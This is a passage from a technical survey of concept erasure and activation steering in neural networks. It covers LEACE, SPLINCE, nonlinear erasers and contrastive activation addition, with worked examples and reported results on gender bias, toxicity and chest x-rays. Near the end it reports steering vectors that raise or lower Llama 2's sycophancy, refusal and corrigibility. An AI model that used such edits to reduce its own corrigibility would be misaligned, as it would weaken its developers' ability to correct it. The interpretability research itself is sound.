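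An edit of the form h′ = Ph + b changes the difference in means from δ = μ₁ − μ₀ to Pδ, so it guards the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. Mean projection always meets this condition. A single round of INLP meets it only if the classifier finds a direction parallel to δ. Every linear edit that guards the concept must therefore remove δ, even if δ contains part of another concept.

The guarantee applies to the activations used to fit the edit. On new inputs, the means will differ slightly because of sampling error. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the squared size of this difference, in standardised coordinates, grows with the ratio of coordinates to fitting examples. The guarantee also requires the network to stay unchanged. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) notes that further training of the lower layers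 can move the concept into directions that a fixed projection does not cover. The paper's system therefore refits its projections every five epochs.

### LEACE, the smallest guarding edit

Many matrices P satisfy Pδ = 0. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the one that changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance between h′ and h. It has three steps. Suppose for now that the activations average to zero, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair.

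The first step is to whiten the activations by replacing h with y = Wh, where W = Σ^(−1/2). Whitened activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their readings along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The difference in means becomes Wδ. Let a be the unit vector in that direction.

The second step is to project out a, which gives y − (a · y)a. This is mean projection in the whitened space, so it guards the concept. It is also the smallest edit that does so. Each coordinate of h is a multiple of a · y plus multiples of readings perpendicular to a. Only a · y is correlated with the concept, so a guarded version of the coordinate cannot contain any of it. The perpendicular readings are uncorrelated with a · y, so they cannot replace any of it. The closest guarded version therefore drops the a · y term and keeps everything else. This holds for each coordinate separately, so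 LEACE is the smallest edit no matter how one weights the coordinates.

The third step is to unwhiten by multiplying by W⁻¹. (If the activations do not vary in some direction, W has no inverse. A pseudoinverse then takes its place, and LEACE leaves that direction unchanged.) For a concept with more than two values, the second step projects out all the whitened differences in means together. When the activations have a mean m other than zero, LEACE applies the steps to h − m and adds m back, so it sets the concept's reading to its average and not to zero. For two groups, the three steps combine into one formula:

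h′ = h − (w · (h − m))δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)

LEACE's projection is oblique because it uses one vector, w, to measure how much to subtract, and subtracts that amount along a different vector, δ. The vector w points in a detecting direction, the one least-squares regression would use to predict the concept, while δ points in a writing direction.

Suppose the activations (x₁, x₂) have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If the difference in class means lies along the first axis, orthogonal projection subtracts x₁ and gives (0, x₂). The mean squared change to the activations is 1, the variance of x₁.

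LEACE first whitens the activation, which multiplies its component along (1, 1) by 0.75 and its component along (1, −1) by 2.24. The whitened difference in means points along a = (0.89, −0.45), and the component of the whitened activation y along a is a · y = (5x₁ − 4x₂)/3. Unwhitening turns one unit along a into 0.6 units along the first axis. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.6 × (5x₁ − 4x₂)/3 = x₁ − 0.8x₂ from the first coordinate, which gives (0.8x₂, x₂). The mean squared change to the activation is the average of (x₁ − 0.8x₂)², which is 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36.

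LEACE can change activations less on average than orthogonal projection because x₂ has the same mean in both groups. x₂ therefore contains no linear information about the concept, but it helps predict x₁, so LEACE uses it to restore the predictable part of x₁. The change is guaranteed to be smaller only on average, and LEACE can move an individual activation farther. For example, it moves (1, −1), an unusual activation when the coordinates are positively correlated, by 1.8 units to (−0.8, −1), whereas orthogonal projection moves it by 1.

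When LEACE is fitted to the four inputs of the two-number network, it reads the concept with w = (0, 1.25) and subtracts along v. The average reading is 0.5, so every input ends up with 0.5v, and the second concept's contribution of 0 or 2u is unchanged. The middle columns of the table compare the edits' effects on h = (2, 1), and the last column gives each edit's mean squared change over the four inputs.

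| Edit | h′ | Class probability | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, reading set to zero | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.45 | 1.82 |
| Orthogonal, reading set to average | (1.46, 0.28) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| LEACE | (1.55, 0.4) | 0.63 | 0.25 |

All three edits guard the concept, but the class probability after removal ranges from 0.45 to 0.63. A report of how much removing a concept lowered a probability is therefore incomplete unless it states the removal method.

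Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that orthogonal projection along the difference in means and LEACE are the same edit when the activations have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Ordinary activations rarely meet these conditions.

An oblique projection can also lengthen an activation, which an orthogonal one never does. In the correlated example, (0, 1) becomes (0.8, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model in turn, the activations in some models grew until the network produced invalid numbers. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with just enough orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from growing. The mixture still guards the concept because both projections send δ to zero.

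If each input's label is known at the time of the edit, an even smaller change can remove the concept. Belrose and colleagues show that the smallest such change subtracts the mean of the input's own group and adds the overall mean. On the four inputs, this gives the same result as LEACE because w happens to predict the label exactly. Labels are usually unavailable when a model is in use.

### When the choice of projection matters

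LEACE is designed to preserve as much of the original activations as possible, but this makes no difference in the common case where someone then refits a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that two such classifiers make identical predictions if they are refitted after projections that eliminate the same directions. In the correlated example, orthogonal projection gives (0, x₂) and LEACE gives (0.8x₂, x₂). Both contain only the information in x₂, so a refitted classifier can make the same predictions from either.

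The projections differ when the later layers stay frozen, or when the refitting penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues tested frozen language models on sentences about people in various professions, and measured how strongly two scores predicted whether the model would continue with "he" or "she". One score measured the profession's stereotype (high for "plumber"), and the other its factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They then removed the stereotype score from the last layer's activations.

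In the unedited Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6, and a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied them by 15.7. Both edits reduced the stereotype multiplier to between 0.8 and 0.9. Orthogonal projection reduced the factual multiplier to 5.9, while LEACE reduced it only to 12.1. LEACE, the smaller edit, therefore preserved more of the factual information, but not all of it.

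Holstege and colleagues also propose SPLICE, an oblique projection that removes the same directions as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the activations and a second, chosen label unchanged. With the factual score as that label, the factual figure rose to 24.3, well above its original value, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve the model's behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE lowered the figure from 19.0 to 13.4, while LEACE lowered it to 7.7. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when SPLICE should outperform LEACE.

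### Removing gender from biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a dataset of short online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. They ran the biographies through BERT and removed gender from the last-layer activation that summarises each text. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. Of the methods they tried, only LEACE achieved this with a small edit. A projection trained by gradient descent came close, but INLP did not.

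They then tested a profession classifier, whose accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original activations to 77.3% on the edited ones. To measure bias, they calculated the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier identified correctly in each profession. The root mean square of this gap over all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the percentage of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

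In their own experiment on the same collection, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 INLP classifiers. The gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. LEACE reduced the gap about as much by removing one direction, and accuracy fell by two percentage points instead of almost six.

However, about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations. The gap rose to 0.158, even though gender was still linearly guarded, and accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%.

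One likely reason is that guardedness compares women and men overall, whereas the gap compares them within each profession. The two-number network can illustrate the difference. Let the first concept be gender and the second a profession, and suppose that three quarters of women but only a quarter of men work in that profession. As before, this makes the difference in means (1.6, 0.8), a mixture of the two concepts. Any projection that eliminates it preserves only the quantity x₁ − 2x₂, which takes these values:

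| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the profession | 0 | −1 |
| In the profession | 2 | 1 |

The average is 0.5 for both men and women, so gender is linearly guarded. Yet gender can be determined perfectly from the number among people in the profession, and also among those outside it. A refitted classifier can predict the profession from this number with a threshold of 0.5. Women in the profession are only 0.5 above the threshold, while men in it are 1.5 above. With a little noise in the activations, the classifier would miss more of the women, and a gender gap would reappear.

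He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If a concept and a task label are associated, no edit can guard the concept both overall and within each task group without removing all linear information about the task. They found the effect in chest x-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

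Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. In their fairness experiments, they trained the classifier in each round of INLP on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. A version of LEACE adapted by He and colleagues instead removes the differences in means within each task group, which takes at most two directions for a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no task. On the x-rays, this recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, while keeping the tubes about as hard to detect within each diagnosis. However, the concept is no longer guarded overall, because the edited activations still predict the diagnosis, which is good evidence of a tube.

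## What linear removal leaves behind and what fuller removal costs

Linear guardedness constrains only the average activation of each group. Two groups' activations can have the same average but spread around it differently, and a nonlinear predictor can use that difference to tell the groups apart.

Suppose the two-number network produces four activations equally often: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for inputs without the concept, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for inputs with it. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear predictor beats a constant guess, and LEACE would leave these activations unchanged. But a small neural network can learn to classify every input correctly, because the product of the two coordinates is always 1 without the concept and −1 with it.

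In real networks too, nonlinear classifiers can detect attributes after linear removal. He et al. used LEACE to remove attributes such as glasses from the activations of four image encoders on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs. They then measured how well classifiers could still detect the attributes, using AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random face with the attribute above a random face without it (0.5 is chance). On the faces used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new faces, linear classifiers averaged 0.54–0.55, while small neural networks averaged 0.86–0.90.

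To stop every predictor from detecting the concept, an edit must make the activations statistically independent of it, meaning their whole distribution is the same whether or not the concept is present. Methods that aim for this differ in how they measure dependence and how they try to preserve the other information in the activations.

### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that gives both groups the same distribution. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the gap between two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This starts from a similarity score for pairs of activations, exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The squared MMD is

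(average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

For the four activations above, with σ = 1, the within-group averages are both 0.509 and the between-group average is 0.135, so the squared MMD is 0.75. Keeping only the first coordinate leaves each group with the values 1 and −1. All three averages are then 0.568, so the MMD is zero. With this similarity score, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

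LEOPARD learns its projection by gradient descent, and the researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer makes the concept harder to recover but discards more of the other information. The method works better if an orthogonal version of LEACE first removes the difference in means, because minimising the MMD alone tends to leave some linear signal.

On the biographies that Belrose and colleagues used to test LEACE, nonlinear classifiers predicted gender from BERT's unedited activations with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9% and profession accuracy to 65.5%. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by less than two more points and profession accuracy by another eleven.

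Fuller removal did less damage to word embeddings. LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 100% to 51.8%, while the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human judgements fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, lowered that correlation to below 0.6. On tweets labelled by dialect, however, LEOPARD hid the dialect less well than either method and lost more information about sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to its use of a linear projection. If a network encodes a concept nonlinearly, a projection may have to discard many dimensions to hide the concept, and any other information in those dimensions is lost too.

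### Tracing the cost of erasure

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a series of trained neural networks. Its method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and smooth functions of the concept. In the four-point example, the product of the activation's coordinates covaries with the concept, so the HSIC is positive. With a rich enough family of functions, the HSIC is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent.

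Earlier kernel methods applied a fixed nonlinear transformation to the activations and then linearly erased the concept from the result. This protects against linear predictors that use the same transformation, but a predictor that adds another nonlinear step may still recover the concept. Obliviator instead minimises the HSIC between the concept and the edited activations themselves.

It does this in rounds of two steps:

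1. It trains an encoder whose output has a low HSIC with the concept but a high HSIC with both the original activation and the input to the current round. If task labels are available, the output must also have a high HSIC with them.
2. It searches for functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with these same useful variables and have no covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

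The second step makes useful information easier for the next encoder to find and keep. After every round, Akbari and colleagues train classifiers to predict the concept and the task, so each experiment produces a curve of task accuracy against concept accuracy. On three text benchmarks, Obliviator brought concept accuracy close to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

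The loss of other information varied considerably between language models. Hiding gender in BERT's activations for the biographies removed much of the information about profession. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B's activations, and with profession labels to guide the erasure, the loss was mild. Both models processed the same biographies, so part of BERT's loss must come from how it encodes gender and profession, rather than from a link between them in the world. The loss also depends on the data used for erasure. When Akbari and colleagues made one dialect increasingly common among happy tweets and the other among sad ones, hiding the dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more.

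### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that turns its input into a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also give the decoder the concept's label. The code then has no need to contain the concept, and a penalty on the HSIC between code and concept pushes it out. The code z serves as the edited activation. Training minimises

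(squared reconstruction error) + λ × HSIC(z, concept)

where λ sets the strength of erasure. In the four-point example, the first coordinate would be an ideal code. It takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in both groups, so it reveals nothing about the concept. The decoder can nevertheless rebuild the whole activation, as (z, z) if the concept is absent and (z, −z) if it is present.

The guarantee is that a code has lost nothing except the concept if it is independent of the concept and allows perfect reconstruction. Write H(X | C) for the uncertainty about the activation X that remains once the concept C is known, and I(X; Z) for the information that the code Z provides about X. For any code that is a fixed function of the activation and independent of the concept,

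I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains when the code and the concept are known. It cannot be negative, so no such code can provide more information than H(X | C). When reconstruction is perfect, the last term is zero and the code reaches this maximum.

The theory assumes that each activation is produced from two independent factors, the concept and everything else, and that different combinations never produce the same activation. Under these assumptions, H(X | C) is the information in "everything else", and the code keeps all of it. However, the theory does not guarantee that training will find such a code. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for many concepts people want to remove, including gender in biographies.

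Simai and colleagues used a simulation to test what happens when the concept depends on "everything else". They represented "everything else" with three random numbers and controlled how strongly the concept depended on the first. The code hid the concept at every level of dependence and preserved the other two numbers almost perfectly. It lost more of the first number as the dependence grew, which is unavoidable if that number reveals the concept.

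On the biographies, the conditional autoencoder preserved far more information about profession than the other nonlinear methods at a similar level of erasure. All the results below use BERT.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
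| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The first two rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the others from Simai and colleagues. The two groups used different classifiers to detect gender, so the LEOPARD figures are only roughly comparable with those below them. The comparison between Obliviator and the autoencoder is more direct. The autoencoder did not use profession labels, and it also did better than Obliviator with three other language models.

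Even so, the codes were not fully independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues tested one set of tweets for statistical dependence between code and dialect. They detected it in none of 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. On the same codes, a neural network predicted the dialect with 52.9% accuracy and a simple nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%, where chance was 50%. If one kind of classifier fails to predict a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the concept has been removed.

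### Writing a new value with the same decoder

Because the decoder takes the concept as an input, a researcher can also change the concept by encoding an activation and decoding it with a different label. In the four-point example, (1, 1) has the code 1, and decoding that code with the concept present gives (1, −1). The other activation without the concept, (−1, −1), becomes (−1, 1). The first edit adds (0, −2) and the second adds (0, 2), so no single steering vector could make both edits.

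The theory needs one more assumption to establish that this edit is correct. In the example, the second coordinate would be an equally good code, because it is also independent of the concept and allows perfect reconstruction. But decoding from it would turn (1, 1) into (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1). The data don't determine which edit is correct, because 1 and −1 are equally common. If the first coordinate were 1 in 70% of inputs both with and without the concept, the second would be 1 in 70% of inputs without the concept and 30% of those with it. Only the first would then be independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues assume an asymmetry of this kind.

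They tried the decoder on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, to make its text less toxic. Replacing the model's final activation at every token with the decoder's output produced unusable text. Encoding and decoding without changing the label did the same damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. They therefore added only the difference between two decodings:

h′ = h + β[d(z, new value) − d(z, old value)]

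Here d is the decoder and β sets the strength. The reconstruction errors largely cancel, and the rest of h stays the same. With β = 1, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector, did almost as well in this test. It reduced toxicity to 0.076, but the text was slightly less fluent and strayed slightly further from the prompt.

### When the concept predicts the task

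If a concept is correlated with the task, someone can infer it from edited activations in two ways. When the task is predicting profession, for example, they can predict a person's profession and guess their gender from that alone. The activations may also contain information that distinguishes men from women within the same profession, which He et al. call conditional leakage.

Their proof that guarding a concept overall conflicts with guarding it within task groups is short. Let π₁ be the share of women who work in a profession and π₀ the share of men, and let β = π₁ − π₀. Take any linear score computed from the edited activations. If the concept is linearly guarded within each task group, the score has the same average for men and women in the profession, g₁, and the same average for men and women outside it, g₀. The average for all women is then g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀), and for all men it is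 g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀). These differ by

β(g₁ − g₀)

Guarding gender overall requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score has the same average inside and outside the profession. This holds for every linear score, so no linear task signal remains.

The conflict remains even with a stronger eraser. He and colleagues also prove that if edited activations are fully independent of a correlated concept, any score informative about the task must depend on the concept within at least one task group. This result applies to Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder to the extent that they achieve independence.

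The argument also gives the size of the gap that overall guarding creates. If belonging to the profession raises a score by d for both men and women, then women's scores must be βd lower than men's, both inside and outside the profession, to offset the higher share of women in the profession.

### SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE

To preserve the task, an editor can either keep the overall guarantee and protect the task signal, or give up the overall guarantee and guard the concept within each task group. SPLINCE, originally called SPLICE, takes the first approach. Holstege and colleagues used this projection to remove stereotypes about professions. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out, it preserves both the direction and the size of the activations' covariance with the task label. Among the edits that do this and guard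 the concept, it is the one that changes the activations least.

The second approach, He and colleagues' task-conditional LEACE, applies LEACE's three steps to the differences in means within the task groups instead of the overall difference. Fitting it requires labels for both the concept and the task, but the result is a single fixed edit that can be applied without labels.

The earlier example of gender and profession in the two-number network shows how the edits differ. There are equal numbers of men and women, and three quarters of the women and one quarter of the men work in the profession, so β = 0.5. The table gives the first coordinate of each activation, the only one the top of the network uses.

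| Edit | Men outside | Women outside | Men inside | Women inside | Average, men | Average, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| LEACE | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| SPLINCE | 0.53 | −1 | 3.6 | 2.07 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.73 | 1.88 |

LEACE makes the overall averages for men and women equal, but it puts women 1 below men in both task groups. It also reduces the average difference between people inside and outside the profession from 2.3 to 1.5. SPLINCE restores that difference to 2.3, which widens the gap between men and women in each task group to 1.53, because the gap is proportional to the task signal. Task-conditional LEACE also preserves the difference of 2.3 and removes the gaps within the task groups, but women's overall average is then 1.15 higher than men's, which is exactly the difference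 their professions imply.

Holstege and colleagues also tested SPLINCE with classifiers refitted with a penalty on large weights. They removed gender from biographies and preserved whether the person was a professor. They varied how strongly gender and being a professor were associated in the training data, then tested on data where the two were unrelated. As the association got stronger, SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE grew in both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group.

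Holstege and colleagues used SPLINCE to remove smiling from the pixels of face photographs while preserving the pixels' covariance with glasses, in a sample where smiling and glasses usually went together. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. This exaggerated the visible evidence of glasses to make up for what removing smiling took away. They warn that SPLINCE can distort activations because it preserves the covariance even when that requires a larger edit, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

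### Tests on faces and chest x-rays

He and colleagues tested the theory on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to hide. The strength of association, measured by the size of β, ranged from zero to 0.68, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, classifiers that also received the task label could still detect the concept within task groups, with an average AUROC of 0.86–0.90 depending on the encoder.

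Most of this leakage was nonlinear, which LEACE does not prevent even when the concept and the task are unrelated. The linear leakage that the proof predicts was smaller. With activations from the image encoder CLIP, a linear classifier given the task label averaged 0.58 over all pairs and 0.62 over the most strongly associated third.

LEACE also made the task harder for linear classifiers. Most of the loss came from comparing faces that differed in the concept as well as the task label. He and colleagues could predict this part of the loss from the unedited activations, with an average error of about 0.003 in AUROC, so someone could estimate it before making the edit. Task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of this part for the most strongly associated concept-task pairs. It made little difference for the others, and its average benefit over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant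 after correction for multiple tests.

The chest x-rays are a more realistic case, because a chest tube shows that the patient has been treated. The association between tubes and collapsed lungs is strong (β = 0.77). The table gives AUROCs on new patients, using activations from an encoder trained on chest x-rays.

| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
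| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, stronger classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one, just as it lowers the scores of women in the profession in the two-number example. Task-conditional LEACE recovered about three quarters of what the linear classifier had lost, but neither edit hid the tubes well from the stronger classifier.

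A routine privacy check would have missed this leakage. After LEACE, a classifier given only the activations detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. The results within diagnosis groups show that the activations still revealed information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis gives, but someone comparing only the two overall figures might conclude that they did not.

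Some of the remaining linear leakage came from applying an edit to patients it was not fitted to. To separate this from the conflict in the proof, He and colleagues also fitted the edits to the same activations they tested. With LEACE, a linear classifier still scored 0.56 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.53 among those with one. With task-conditional LEACE, the classifier scored 0.50 and 0.48, as the theory predicts. But the medical evidence covers only one pair of labels, and each test set contained only 34 x-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung.

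In the same x-rays, an edit that uses each input's own concept label made the leakage worse. The edit takes every image with a tube and subtracts the average difference between images with and without one. Much of that difference comes from the collapsed lung, so the edit subtracts too much and creates a new difference between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. A neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes within diagnosis groups rose from 0.877 to 0.944 after the edit.

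## Adding a concept by moving along its direction

Hiding a concept from a model does not make the model express the opposite concept. For example, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) note in *Representation Surgery* that a language model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text might even write more toxic text. Getting harmless text requires steering, which moves the activations towards those that harmless text produces. Steering methods differ mainly in how far they move each activation.

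### From a fixed step to a matched distribution

The simplest variant adds the same step, αv, to every activation. In the running example, α = 1 moves (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8) and raises every activation's reading along v by 1, whatever it was before. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation. The step does not depend on how much of the behaviour the model already shows, so the strength alone does not determine where an activation ends up.

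The alternative is to fix the end point. The researcher chooses a target reading τ and moves each activation just far enough to reach it:

h′ = h + (τ − v · h)v

With τ = 0 this is orthogonal projection. For h = (2, 1), a target of 3 gives the same result as adding v. The two edits diverge for an activation such as (1, −2), whose reading is −1:

| Activation | Edit | h′ | Reading | Class probability |
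|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | None | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.73 |
| (2, 1) | Add v | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | 0.83 |
| (2, 1) | Set reading to 3 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | 0.83 |
| (1, −2) | None | (1, −2) | −1 | 0.50 |
| (1, −2) | Add v | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 0.65 |
| (1, −2) | Set reading to 3 | (3.4, 1.2) | 3 | 0.92 |

Setting a target relies on an accurate reading, but a reading along v can include other concepts. For example, (2, 0), one of the four inputs used earlier, lacks the concept but has a reading of 1.2. Setting its reading to 1 therefore moves it backwards along v, to (1.88, −0.16), when adding the concept should have produced (2.6, 0.8). Measuring with the detecting direction w = (0, 1.25) and still moving along v fixes this. Since w · h is 0 for (2, 0), the edit adds one full v.

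Singh and colleagues start from groups of activations instead of single ones. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean activations without and with the concept. Mean matching leaves activations with the concept alone and shifts the others by the difference in means:

h′ = h + (μ₁ − μ₀)

Mean matching adds μ₁ − μ₀, the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it, to every activation that lacks the concept. Singh and colleagues prove that no affine edit of these activations (one that multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector) can equalise the two means with a smaller mean squared change. Any such edit must move the activations by μ₁ − μ₀ on average. The mean squared size of the moves is the squared length of that average plus the variance of the moves around it, and the variance is zero when every activation moves identically. This justifies the common practice of using the difference in means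 as a steering vector, and it suggests the full difference as a natural strength. Unlike plain addition, mean matching requires deciding which activations lack the concept. Singh and colleagues used a small neural network for this in one experiment, and in another they checked which of the two means was closer.

Two groups with equal means can still have different spreads, so the fourth variant matches the covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁ as well:

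h′ = μ₁ + A(h − μ₀), where A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2)

In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. If readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without the concept, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 with it, a reading of 1 becomes 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, whereas mean matching would make it 4.

Matching covariances can change a concept that mean matching cannot. Suppose the activations are two-dimensional and both groups have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each coordinate, but the correlation between the coordinates is 0.6 without the concept and −0.6 with it. Mean matching does nothing because the means are already equal. Covariance matching halves each activation's component along (1, 1) and doubles its component along (1, −1), which changes the correlation from 0.6 to −0.6.

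If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and only the shift remains. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that steering with a difference in means implicitly assumes this equality. Matching more of the distribution is not always better, because full matching, like adding the difference in means, also adds any other concept that tends to accompany the intended one. Gaintseva and colleagues distinguish matching the distribution from switching one concept while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

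Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of matching on the biographies described earlier. They moved the activations of men's biographies onto those of women's biographies and then trained a profession classifier on the result. With BERT, mean matching reduced the gender gap in the classifier's accuracy only from 0.155 to 0.141, about as much as LEACE did. Also matching the covariance reduced the gap to 0.093, and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.5%. On tweets in two dialects, matching the covariance made little difference.

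Singh and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with mean matching and to 0.29 with covariance matching. The text also became less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with mean matching and to 30.7 with covariance matching. Other methods reached toxicity scores as low as 0.21, but they needed further training or extra computation during generation. Singh and colleagues suggest that their edits may have reduced toxicity less partly because they were fitted to activations at the ends of complete sentences but applied at every step of generation.

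### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a widely used way to find and apply a steering vector in language models. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested it on seven behaviours of the chat model Llama 2, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusing requests, and corrigibility (accepting correction from developers).

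The data are multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. A question on corrigibility, for example, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The researchers make two copies of the prompt, end one with the letter of the consenting answer and the other with the letter of the refusing answer, and record the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all questions:

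v = average of [h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter)]

This is a difference in means, but the pairing makes the two groups of prompts identical except for the final letter. Turner and colleagues had used a single pair. Averaging over hundreds of pairs tends to cancel out the peculiarities of individual questions, as well as the difference between the letters A and B if each is the matching answer equally often.

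Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by steering at every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and measuring the effect on held-out questions. In the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model, steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours. Activations began to cluster by behaviour about a third of the way through the network, so much earlier layers may not yet represent the behaviour. Adding the layer-13 vector at other layers also worked, sometimes better, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17, possibly because the model has already used the information by then.

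*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering usually works best at about half the model's depth. That is a reasonable first guess, but the best depth varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the best layers in four models. They lay 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

The researcher must also decide which tokens to edit. Turner and colleagues added their vector at the start of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt, so it affected each word the model wrote, but they suspect that editing fewer, well-chosen positions would allow larger steps before the text deteriorates.

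*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations on the same response with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Neither adding a constant vector at every token nor setting every token's reading to the same target reproduces this pattern.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the CAA vector raised the average probability of the matching answer on multiple-choice questions for six of the seven behaviours, for example from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility. For sycophancy, the probability fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability for all seven. GPT-4 also rated free-form answers from the smaller model on a ten-point scale. The score for corrigibility rose from 2.8 to 4.7, but the score for refusal stayed at 4.6.

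### Why strength depends on the size of activations

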